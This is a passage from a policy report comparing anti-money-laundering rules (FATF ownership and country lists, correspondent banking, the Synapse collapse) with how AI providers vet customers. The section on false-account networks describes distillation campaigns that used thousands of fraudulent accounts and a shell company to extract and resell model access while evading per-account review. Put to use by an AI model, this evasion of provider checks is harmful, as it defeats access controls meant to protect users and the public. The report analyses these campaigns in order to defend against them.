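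The Treasury argues that nearly all the affected businesses obey the law and that reporting burdened them. The same complaint about disproportionate checks led the FATF to encourage simplified measures. But an exemption based on where a company is registered doesn't separate low-risk companies from high-risk ones. It exempts an American shell company with a hidden owner as well as a bakery. Banks must still ask American companies who owns them, but they can't compare the answers with FinCEN reports, because FinCEN will have none on these companies.

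In the EU, the dispute has been over who may see ownership registers. The Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive replaced it with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and gave member states until 10 July 2026 to put this into law. Banks have access for their due diligence, but it is less clear whether an AI provider would. The directive covers people about to do business with a company only if they want to avoid a link to money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing, and a provider worried about misuse of its model may not fit that description.

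The UK has kept its register public, but for years it accepted names without proof of identity. Findley and colleagues found one entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another for a Mr XXXXXX. Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identities, with the requirement phased in over a year.

Early compliance was poor among people with significant control (PSCs), who matter most here. By the end of June 2026, only 42% of PSCs had told the registrar, Companies House, that they had verified their identity, compared with 55% of directors (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). In September, the Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions (2026, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, and another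 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

Identity verification should remove obviously fake names, such as "Mr XXXXXX", from the UK company register. It is less effective against a nominee with a real passport, because it proves that the person exists but not that they own the company. A bank that finds a verified name in the register still has to ask whether that person could plausibly have paid for the business and seems to know how it runs.

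### Researchers who asked for anonymous companies

Rules against hidden ownership also depend on the firms that set up companies for other people. Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested these firms in 2010 and 2011 by posing as customers.

The researchers used web searches to find 3,773 providers and emailed them as 21 fictitious consultants from different countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep the business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. If a reply didn't list the documents, the researchers asked again. They approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, for a total of 7,146 approaches. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and parts of the text to measure whether providers treated riskier customers more strictly.

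The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider wanted an authenticated copy of a government photo ID, and as partially compliant if an ordinary copy was enough. In 616 of the 2,781 replies (22%), the provider asked for no identification, and in another 747 it refused the business.

When the experiment randomly varied the customers' profiles, providers hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers, which is the most worrying result for a risk-based system. In some cases they did the opposite of what the rules intend. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that providers complied with the rules less often when customers offered to pay extra. They replied less often to customers who looked like a corruption risk, but also complied less often with the rules for those customers.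 Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. On average, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 offshore providers to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with about ten in the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries and about 12 in developing countries. American providers ignored most of the 2,996 emails sent to them, but 274 of the 660 that replied (just over 40%) asked for no identification. The US ownership register would have covered the companies that these firms sell if it had survived.

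Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared providers' behavior with the grades that the FATF gives countries, using 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The grades for two Recommendations, on banks' customer checks and on the duties of company providers and other professions, barely predicted how firms behaved. The grade for the Recommendation on company ownership, now number 24, did predict behavior, but explained less than 4% of the variation between firms. The grades came from the FATF's older inspections, which mainly assessed written law. Allred and colleagues also found that firms in tax havens, unlike those elsewhere, became more careful when an email mentioned the international rules. Years of outside pressure on the havens may explain this.

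The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with slightly over 5,400 approaches. The table gives the results as a share of all approaches, including those that got no answer.

| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for authenticated photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |

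Among providers that answered, the share asking for no identification rose from 22% to roughly 25%. Findley and colleagues are cautious about this change because the second search for providers was more thorough and the industry had changed, so the two samples differ. The safer conclusion is that a decade of new ownership rules had produced no visible improvement.

The test has some limits. The researchers never bought a company, so a provider that seemed careless by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Around 60% of approaches got no answer, and some of those providers may have been screening out a suspicious customer. Findley and colleagues think this was rare, because outright refusals hardly varied with the customer's risk. The test also covered only company providers, many in places that don't regulate the trade, whereas banks have supervisors and much larger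 compliance departments. But in a companion study, the researchers asked banks for accounts for shell companies, and the banks also paid remarkably little attention to risk.

The experiment gives AI companies a reason not to rely on a customer's company registration. The person who set up the company may never have learned who it was for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask about owners

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic list for organizations are good evidence that a company exists and of who is applying on its behalf. The table compares the documents for OpenAI's general business verification and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with what a bank needs to trace an owner.

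| Needed to trace an owner | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the company exists | Legal name and address; registration or tax number and official documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number |
| A link between the applicant and the company | Proof of authority if requested | An administrator's account, using the company's email domain if it has one |
| Shareholders and their percentages at each level | Not listed | Not listed |
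| Nominees, voting agreements and rights to appoint directors | Not listed | Not listed |
| Identity of the person at the top of the chain | Not listed | Not listed |
| A senior manager, if there is no owner to name | Not listed | Name and title of an approving officer, but only for services or products offered to customers |
| Notice when the owners change | Not listed | Not listed |

The person who submits the application is often an employee. In the example above, one of the testing firm's staff would probably submit it, and neither Ana nor the holding company would appear in the application.

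The companies may find owners in other ways, such as through the commercial databases used for risk screening, which often cover ownership. A reviewer can also look up an applicant by its registration number. This is free and takes a few minutes for a British company, but an American company's number usually leads to a state record that does not name the beneficial owners.

The gap is stranger at Anthropic, because the company already bases some decisions on ownership. For instance, it does not sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. To enforce such a rule, a provider has to learn who owns its customers, and asking them would be an obvious first step.

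Asking applicants to name their real owner would be useful even though a dishonest applicant could lie. The provider could check a written answer, and would have a clear reason to close the account if the answer was false. Asking would also help the provider show later that it had taken reasonable care, since failing to identify an owner is hard to defend if the provider never asked.

AI providers could ask a different question about ownership than banks do. Banks care about ownership partly because the owner may receive the criminal's profits, which makes Ana's €24,000 relevant. An AI provider has more reason to care who can tell the firm's testers what to attack or demand to see what they find. Ana can probably do both, and Carl probably can't. For this purpose, multiplication is the least useful of the four methods, and the second step of the cascade matters more than the first.

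Knowing who controls a company is also a limited guide to danger, and ownership checks mainly help when the company itself is a front. An employee with a login and no shares can misuse a model without any owner knowing, and an investor with 60% of a large company may have no practical way to reach its security team.

Ownership checks would be manageable if a provider limited them to its higher tiers. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply in a year for access to do offensive security work, and a reviewer spends an average of two hours checking who owns each one. That comes to 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee. Most applicants would have simple ownership, so the reviewer could spend longer on the few with holding companies in several countries.

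### Networks of false accounts

The abuse that AI companies have described in most detail involves thousands of accounts that secretly serve one organization. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but Anthropic's terms did not permit these companies to distill Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

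Larger campaigns followed. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of holding over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, including more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). These are one company's findings about its competitors. Anthropic states that it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same activity.

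Such a network is hard to detect by reviewing one account at a time, a problem banks also have with money mules. In the campaign described in the June letter, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some accounts must have been far more active than others, but a provider that reviewed a typical one alone might have found nothing odd about it.

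Asking who owned the customer would probably have done little to stop most of these accounts, because the cascade starts from a real company and works upwards, whereas a false account has an invented customer. The better defenses are to make each identity harder to obtain and to look for links between accounts. OpenAI makes identities harder to obtain by letting each person verify only one account or organization, for the products that require verification. If 24,000 accounts each needed a different real person, a network of that size would be much harder to build. Anthropic found the February campaigns by looking at patterns across many accounts.

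One case does look like a front company in the banking sense. Anthropic reports that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax and did not disclose its parent. If a company like that applied for an account in its own name, it might accurately give its legal name, address and registration number. But if the provider also asked who controlled it, the company would have to name its parent or lie.

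After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, and it bans the accounts of those who do not. This resembles the duty in Recommendation 10 to check a customer again when suspicion or doubt arises. Waiting for such signs spares most users an identity check, but the provider may already have answered many requests by then. Copying a model takes many answers, so a late check can still prevent much of the harm.

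Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Its vetting of customers may be part of the reason. But the labs could already get much of what they wanted from publicly available models, so they may not have tried very hard to reach the restricted ones.

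## Country lists and ownership bans

Tracing the real owner of every customer is slow, so banks also look at where a customer comes from. The FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak defenses against money laundering, and banks must treat the two lists differently. AI companies also keep country lists, but they use them to decide who can be a customer.

### Getting onto the grey list

Countries on the grey list have serious gaps in their controls and have promised to close them by agreed dates. Listing usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries grade a government on the 40 Recommendations and on 11 "Immediate Outcomes", which measure whether its controls work in practice.

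Under the procedures published by the FATF (2024) for the current round of evaluations, any one of these results leads to a referral:

- poor ratings (non-compliant or only partially compliant) on 15 or more Recommendations;
- poor ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which include customer due diligence and suspicious transaction reports;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low;
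- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

A government with direct knowledge of a problem in another country can also nominate that country for review. Countries that refuse to take part in evaluations, or to publish them on time, face review too.

The FATF prioritizes referred countries that are FATF members, have high incomes, or have more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). It monitors the others less closely. A priority country usually gets a year to fix its problems. If a regional group of experts then finds that the country has not fixed enough of them, the group draws up an action plan with it. The FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to the plan and puts the country on the list.

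A government has plenty of warning before its country is listed. Bosnia and Herzegovina received its evaluation in December 2024 and joined the list in June 2026, with nine tasks to complete, including making company ownership information accurate and prosecuting more money laundering.

### Getting off it

When a country completes its plan, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days. They meet officials, private firms and a minister to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The FATF's Plenary, its decision-making meeting, then decides by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

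Monaco made its commitment in June 2024, and the FATF judged its plan substantially complete two years later. Monaco left the grey list on 30 October 2026 (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). The Democratic Republic of the Congo left the same day, after four years on the list.

A country can stay on the grey list indefinitely. Haiti has been on it since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines, but the FATF (2026) still encourages it to finish its action plan and has not moved it to the black list. Most countries are eventually removed. SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists* reproduces figures showing that, by October 2024, the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and removed 85 of them.

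### The black list and the position in late 2026

The FATF can move a country to the black list, which is for more serious cases, if the country refuses to commit to a plan or makes too little progress. It first asks other countries to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence. If the listed country still doesn't cooperate, the FATF can also call for countermeasures.

The October 2026 Plenary removed four countries from the grey list and left the black list unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Eighteen of the 22 countries named in June in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) remained on the grey list.

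| List | Countries after 30 October 2026 | What the FATF calls for |
|---|---|---|
| **Grey** | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Taking the listing into account when assessing risk |
| **Black** | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| **Black** | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures |

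The FATF does not automatically carry out its threats. In May, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) warned that the FATF would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it made no further progress by June. In October, Myanmar still faced only enhanced due diligence. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the grey list and that the FATF put it on notice for slow reform.

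### What a bank has to do

Under Recommendation 19, countries must require enhanced due diligence on customers and transactions from a country when the FATF calls for it. The measures must be effective and proportionate to the risk. Countries must also be able to impose countermeasures, such as stopping a listed country's banks from opening branches or limiting transactions with people there. Banks must carry out the countermeasures their own government adopts.

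At present, the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence only for the three countries on the black list. In its grey-list statement, the FATF says that it "does not call for" these measures for grey-listed countries. It asks countries to consider the listing in their risk analysis and warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) passes on the same advice to the firms it supervises. Many people in the compliance business nevertheless believe that the call for enhanced due diligence covers the grey list too. MemberCheck, which writes guidance for financial institutions, tells them that they are "expected to apply enhanced due diligence" to customers from grey-listed countries.

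Suppose an exporter scores 2 on all four factors in the earlier scoring example, for a total of 2. If the exporter is Kenyan and the grey listing raises its country score to 4, the total rises to 2.5, which is still medium risk. A Burmese exporter would need enhanced checks whatever its total, because the black list overrides the score.

National law can be stricter than the FATF, which may explain some of the confusion. In 2021, the UK began requiring banks to apply enhanced checks to customers in grey-listed countries as well. It first used its own list of high-risk countries, then replaced that list in January 2024 with a direct reference to both FATF lists. In 2025, the government proposed limiting the requirement to the black list. A bank therefore has to check its own country's rules before treating a grey listing as just one factor among several.

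### Does listing hurt a country?

The best-known estimate of how listing affects capital flows comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways, and some might have lost investors without being listed. Kida and Paetzold therefore used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for.

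They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For an economy of $50 billion, that would be $3.8 billion. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans and deposits, by 3.6%. (These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to the total.)

This effect is surprisingly large, given that the FATF does not call for enhanced checks on countries on this list. Some of it may come from banks and investors doing more than the FATF asks. Some may not come from listing, because the method can control only for variables in the data. A corruption scandal, for instance, could scare off investors and also lead to a bad evaluation. And if some of the lost money was criminal, losing that money would be a success.

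Earlier studies disagree about whether listing has much effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki's *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) used data from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro's *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017) found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on international bank flows. These studies measure different flows and partly different lists, so they don't directly contradict Kida and Paetzold. Listing probably does many countries some economic harm, but 7.6% of GDP is a poor forecast for any particular one.

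The pressure also appears to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. It is much harder to show that listing reduces the crime itself. Allred and colleagues found that FATF grades were a poor guide to the behavior of firms that set up companies.

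### Power and size

Critics complain that listing depends on a country's political weight. Governments do use FATF meetings to pursue their disputes. At the October 2026 meeting, India raised Pakistan's failure to act against Masood Azhar, the head of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). Pakistan did not go back on the list, so a rival's complaint is not enough by itself to get a country listed.

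A country's allies may have more influence than its rivals over whether it is listed, because the FATF's public statements require consensus. But if the regional experts agree on a proposal, the Plenary needs consensus to change it, which makes it harder for one government to protect an ally. Russia, whose membership the FATF has suspended, is on neither list.

None of the 18 grey-listed countries is an FATF member. Members can be listed, as Türkiye and South Africa both have been, and the current criteria give every referred member priority for review. But rich countries can have serious gaps without being listed. Findley and colleagues found it easier to get an offer of an untraceable company in wealthy OECD countries than in tax havens. The British Virgin Islands is on the grey list, while the United States, which has exempted its own companies from its ownership register, is not. This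 comparison covers only one part of the standard, so it doesn't prove that the FATF misjudged either place.

The other complaint is that the lists punish poor countries, which have few trained investigators and little influence on world finance. The FATF (2024) responded by changing its criteria in October 2024. It now gives priority to countries with financial sectors of about $10 billion or more, double the previous threshold, and it can give countries that the United Nations classes as least developed two years instead of one to make improvements. The FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

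The relief may be less generous than the FATF's announcement suggests. According to the announcement, the FATF will not give a least developed country priority unless members agree that the country poses a significant risk. But if the country has more than $10 billion in broad money, the October 2024 procedures require members to agree that it does *not* pose a significant risk before it goes into the pool. Because the FATF works by consensus, this difference could decide what happens when members disagree.

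The FATF also tightened one test by cutting the number of poor ratings that can trigger a referral from 20 to 15, which should bring in more of the larger countries. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wanted the FATF to go further. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he called for higher standards for the international financial centers that still help move illicit money.

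### Where AI companies sell

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and in 2025 none of the lists included mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places in July 2024. A resident of an unsupported country cannot gain access by providing better documents, however legitimate their work is.

These lists have little in common with the FATF's. China is an FATF member and is on neither FATF list, while Kenya and Vietnam are on the grey list but all three companies have offered their models there. The difference is reasonable because the FATF assesses how well a government controls illicit finance, which has little to do with what people in that country might do with an AI model. The FATF's lists may be a useful warning sign for sellers of computing power, but they would probably be a poor measure of country risk for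 access to models.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A rule based only on location is easy to avoid, because a company in an unsupported country can buy access through a foreign subsidiary. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic closed this gap by barring organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

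Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when the companies operate abroad. It also worried that subsidiaries would use its models to help foreign militaries or to train competing models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

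Under the rule, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese group cannot use Claude. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a French company does not exceed the 50% threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese company controlled it. A Paris startup owned by a Chinese citizen is not barred by the 50% test, because the test is based on shares held by companies, not on the owner's nationality.

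Anthropic's 50% threshold is twice the 25% at which a bank must usually name an owner. A higher figure makes sense because a bank names an owner in order to investigate further, whereas Anthropic's rule excludes the company outright. At 25%, the rule would also exclude many companies in which the Chinese investor had little say.

OpenAI's and Google's public policies at the time depended mainly on where the customer was, so the same Singapore subsidiary might have lost access to Claude but kept access to a rival model. A ban by one provider therefore does more to protect its own models from being copied than to keep AI from a foreign military. Government limits on foreign access to models and chips can cover every provider.

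The rule also depends on honest customers. A well-known Chinese group's subsidiary with a legal department will probably obey it, but a lab willing to create 25,000 fake customers will not. The large copying campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese labs in 2026 came after the ban.

### Extra scrutiny or exclusion

| | FATF grey list | FATF black list | AI supported-country lists | Anthropic's ownership rule |
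|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A public body of 40 members, by consensus | The same body | Each provider | Anthropic |
| **Criteria** | Published, with numerical thresholds | Published, but with more room for judgment | General reasons at most | More than 50% ownership, or control by other means |
| **Way off** | An action plan, a visit and a decision | Completing the action plan | No published procedure | A new owner, or a change to the list of regions |
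| **Effect on a customer** | One risk factor among several | Enhanced checks, sometimes countermeasures | No service | No service |

A private company is entitled to choose its markets, and it may have security reasons that it cannot publish. It cannot make a foreign government reform, so an action plan for China would be pointless. But it could publish the factors it uses and review its list on fixed dates, as the FATF does three times a year.

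The biggest difference is that AI providers have no equivalent of the grey list. A bank could open an account for a German dental software company that is 60% owned by a Chinese investor after asking more questions about the investor, but Anthropic's rule excludes that company from even the least dangerous model. A total ban is easier to defend for a model that writes exploits. For ordinary models, the provider could accept such companies if they named their owners and agreed to closer monitoring. The risk of distillation would remain, since it can use ordinary models too, but the provider would know whose account to watch.

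## Correspondent banks and AI resellers

Country lists and ownership rules apply to the customer a company deals with, but some customers resell the service. A bank in Nairobi may hold an account at a bank in New York so that its own customers can receive dollars. A software company may buy access to an AI model so that its own users can prompt it. The New York bank and the AI provider then serve people they have never dealt with, and must decide how much of the checking they can leave to the intermediary.

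### Reliance, outsourcing and correspondent banking

The FATF has different rules for three arrangements that people often confuse.

Recommendation 17 covers reliance, where one institution uses another's customer checks. If national law permits, a bank opening an account for someone an insurer has already checked can use the insurer's checks on identity, ownership and purpose. The bank must get the resulting information immediately and be satisfied that the insurer will provide copies of the documents without delay if asked. The insurer must be regulated and supervised for the same customer-checking duties, and the bank must consider the risk of the country where the insurer is based.

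In outsourcing, the bank hires a contractor to check the customer. The contractor follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control, and doesn't need its own supervisor because its work counts as the bank's.

In both cases the bank remains responsible if the checks are bad. American regulators say in guidance quoted in Fenwick's *Bank-Fintech Partnerships Under Scrutiny* that using third parties "does not diminish or remove banking organizations' responsibilities".

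The distinction between outsourcing and reliance matters most for monitoring, which Recommendation 17 does not cover. The Central Bank of the UAE, for instance, lets insurers outsource ongoing customer monitoring but not rely on a third party for it. A firm that checked someone's passport two years ago does not see how that person now uses another company's product.

In correspondent banking, the customer is another bank, called the respondent, which uses its account at the correspondent bank to serve its own customers. FATF Recommendation 13 sets the conditions for these relationships.

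| | Reliance | Outsourcing | Correspondent banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intermediary's role** | Has already checked the customer for its own purposes | Checks the customer for the bank | Is the bank's customer |
| **Whose procedures apply** | The intermediary's | The bank's | The intermediary's, after the bank has assessed them |
| **Supervision of the intermediary** | Required | Not required | The bank must judge its quality |
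| **Ongoing monitoring** | Stays with the bank | The bank may outsource it | The respondent watches its customers, and the correspondent watches the respondent |

### What a correspondent bank has to know

Recommendation 13, reproduced by the CFATF, adds several steps to ordinary due diligence. The correspondent must learn about the respondent's business, its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including whether it has been investigated for money laundering. It must also assess the respondent's controls, get approval from senior management, and understand which bank is responsible for what. Simplified checks are never appropriate when a correspondent makes cross-border payments for a respondent's customers, according to the FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016).

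The correspondent does not have to check the respondent's customers. Many banks believed it did, and the FATF blames much of the confusion on the phrase "know your customer's customer". This belief was one of several reasons banks were closing the accounts of respondents in some regions. Checking everyone would be impractical, because a correspondent with 1,000 respondents, each serving 100,000 people, would have to identify 100 million people.

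The correspondent bank monitors the respondent's account and asks about payments that look wrong. If a Kenyan tea exporter sends $900,000 to a jeweller in Dubai, the New York bank can ask the Nairobi bank how long it has known the exporter, who owns the company and what the payment was for. It normally asks after the payment has gone through. If the Nairobi bank has ignored earlier questions, the New York bank should consider that when deciding how closely to monitor the account.

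Many correspondents begin assessing a respondent's controls with a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. It covers ownership, products, customer checks, monitoring, sanctions screening, staff training and audit. The standard form saves work because a respondent can give every correspondent the same answers, but those answers are self-reported, so the FATF treats the questionnaire as a starting point. For riskier respondents, it suggests that correspondents read the independent audit of the respondent's controls, interview its compliance officers and possibly visit its offices.

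The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) are meant for cross-border relationships. Each bank decides how far to apply them to domestic ones, which may be less risky.

### Direct access, nested banks and shell banks

With an ordinary correspondent account, the tea exporter asks the Nairobi bank to make a payment, which then instructs the New York bank. With a payable-through account, the exporter can use the New York account directly, for example by writing checks on it. The conditions are stricter because the Nairobi bank no longer handles each payment first. The New York bank must be able to identify the person using the account. It must also be satisfied that the Nairobi bank has properly checked everyone with direct access and can supply information about any of them on request.

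In a nested relationship, a smaller bank in Uganda uses the Nairobi bank's account to gain access to the New York bank. The FATF permits this if the New York bank knows about the arrangement and understands where the Ugandan bank operates and how the Nairobi bank controls the risk. Payment instructions must name all the parties. The New York bank must also have a way to detect nested banks that the Nairobi bank has not disclosed.

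Each extra layer makes it harder to trace a payment. If every bank in a chain of three could identify the people behind 95% of its payments, the correspondent could trace only about 86% of payments to a person (0.95³).

The FATF bans correspondent relationships with shell banks. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and isn't part of an effectively supervised financial group. The people who run the bank must be in the country for it to have a physical presence, so a local agent or a few junior staff don't count. A correspondent must also make sure its respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts. More due diligence would achieve little, since a shell bank has nobody to inspect and no supervisor to ask.

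### How Synapse lost track of its customers' money

Synapse Financial Technologies, an American company, connected banks with consumer finance apps that were not banks. The apps dealt with the customers, the banks held the money, and Synapse passed instructions between them. The account below comes mainly from the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, filed against Synapse.

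At first, Synapse worked with a single bank, Evolve. By September 2023, both companies knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less for the apps' users than it should have. Each has publicly blamed the other for the gap.

Synapse had meanwhile begun to spread users' money across several banks. A user's wages might arrive at Evolve, and Synapse would then move them to a pooled account that a Synapse subsidiary held at a second bank, AMG. Evolve processed the user's card payments, while a third bank, Lineage, might process transfers. Synapse was responsible for tracking how much of the money at each bank belonged to each user.

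Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A buyer was willing to take over the business if Synapse and Evolve resolved their dispute and fully funded the accounts at Evolve, but the two companies could not agree. On 11 May, Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed users' balances and transactions. Synapse also stopped sending Evolve daily ledger reports. Evolve froze the users' accounts that day, and Lineage froze its part too.

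People could not use their cards, pay their rent or receive their wages. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Announces Legal Action Against Synapse Financial Technologies* (2025) reports that this affected more than $265 million in over 100,000 accounts. The records Synapse sent the banks on 17 May did not match the banks' own. A court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks together held $60–90 million less than Synapse's records showed. Some users waited more than eight months for whatever money the banks could return.

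The arrangement lacked a condition that the FATF sets for both reliance on third parties (Recommendation 17) and payable-through accounts (Recommendation 13), which is that the bank can get information about the people behind an account when it asks. Evolve could get it only while Synapse was able and willing to provide it. Recommendation 13 also requires a correspondent bank to settle who is responsible for what, and the two companies' quarrel over the deficit suggests that they had not. Neither Recommendation was written for this case, since Synapse was a technology company and the loss had nothing to do with laundering. But a bank also needs to know whose money it holds in order to check whether the owner is a criminal.

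Evolve's regulator found in 2023 examinations that the bank had no effective framework for managing the risks of its fintech partnerships (Federal Reserve, 2024). The Federal Reserve ordered improvements on 14 June 2024, about a month after the freeze. It described the order as independent of the Synapse bankruptcy, so the order doesn't prove that better oversight of Synapse would have saved the money.

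A court entered an agreed judgment against Synapse in September 2025. CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that the penalty was $1 because a penalty of any size lets the regulator compensate victims from a central fund. The CFPB plans to pay them $46 million, according to EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout*. That is about half to three-quarters of the estimated shortfall.

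An AI provider could end up in Evolve's position. If a company sends all its app users' prompts through one account, it may hold the only record of who wrote which prompt. The provider might discover a dangerous request after the company has gone out of business, or the company might refuse to answer. A contractual right to request the records would not have helped Evolve much in May 2024. Receiving regular copies of the records, or a user identifier with each request, would be safer.

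### Five kinds of AI intermediary

The table matches some common AI arrangements with their closest equivalents in banking.

| AI arrangement | Closest banking arrangement | What the FATF would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor that checks applicants' identity documents | Outsourcing | The provider sets the procedures and stays responsible |
| A security firm that uses the model for its clients | Ordinary correspondent account | The provider assesses how the firm controls its work |
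| An app that passes users' prompts to the model | Payable-through account | The app has checked its users and can identify them on request |
| A cloud platform that sells another company's model | Payable-through account | The same, plus a clear division of responsibilities |
| An unauthorized reseller | Undisclosed nested relationship | The provider looks for it and acts when it finds it |

The vendor is the easiest case. Persona checks applicants' documents for OpenAI, but OpenAI decides who gets access. Bank regulators want the same division of work.

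If an AI provider accepted a check that someone else had made for a different purpose, that would be reliance. Anthropic does something similar when it accepts a testing firm's accreditation from CREST. This would not meet Recommendation 17, because CREST is an industry body and is not supervised for customer checks. The provider should treat the accreditation as one piece of useful evidence about the firm and still make its own checks.

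### Security firms and the products they build

OpenAI bars customers with Daybreak access from reselling it, embedding it in their own products or passing it on to outside users. Approval covers internal security work only. Companies that want to serve clients must apply to a separate partner program. OpenAI says the program offers two routes. In managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. In product integrations, the partner builds the model into a tool with limited functions and "curated outputs".

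The trade magazine Pipeline reports that partners can use either Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red, depending on the work. Under both, direct access to the model stays with the partner. For example, Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reports that Darktrace, a security company, will use OpenAI's models inside workflows it manages, with restrictions on inputs and outputs. Its customers will not be able to use the models as a general-purpose assistant for hacking or defense.

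Anthropic also approves its Cyber Verification Program for internal use by default. A company that wants to serve others must get each service or product approved separately, and doing so without approval is grounds for removal from the program. Anthropic distinguishes three types:

- In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude for a client, who never prompts the model and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic is accepting applications.
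- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is accepting applications for Defense Access only, and the company must let Anthropic retain data.
- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications.

Under an earlier version of the rules, written when Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for either kind of product, a product was also unconstrained if customers could see the model's responses as written. This is a sensible test, because a scanner with a single button gives its user no way to ask for an exploit but could still reveal one if it displayed everything the model wrote.

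Managed services and constrained products resemble ordinary correspondent accounts, because the client can act only through the intermediary. An unconstrained product resembles a payable-through account, which the FATF allows under strict conditions. Anthropic does not yet allow the AI equivalent for its restricted tiers. It has good reason to be stricter, because it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

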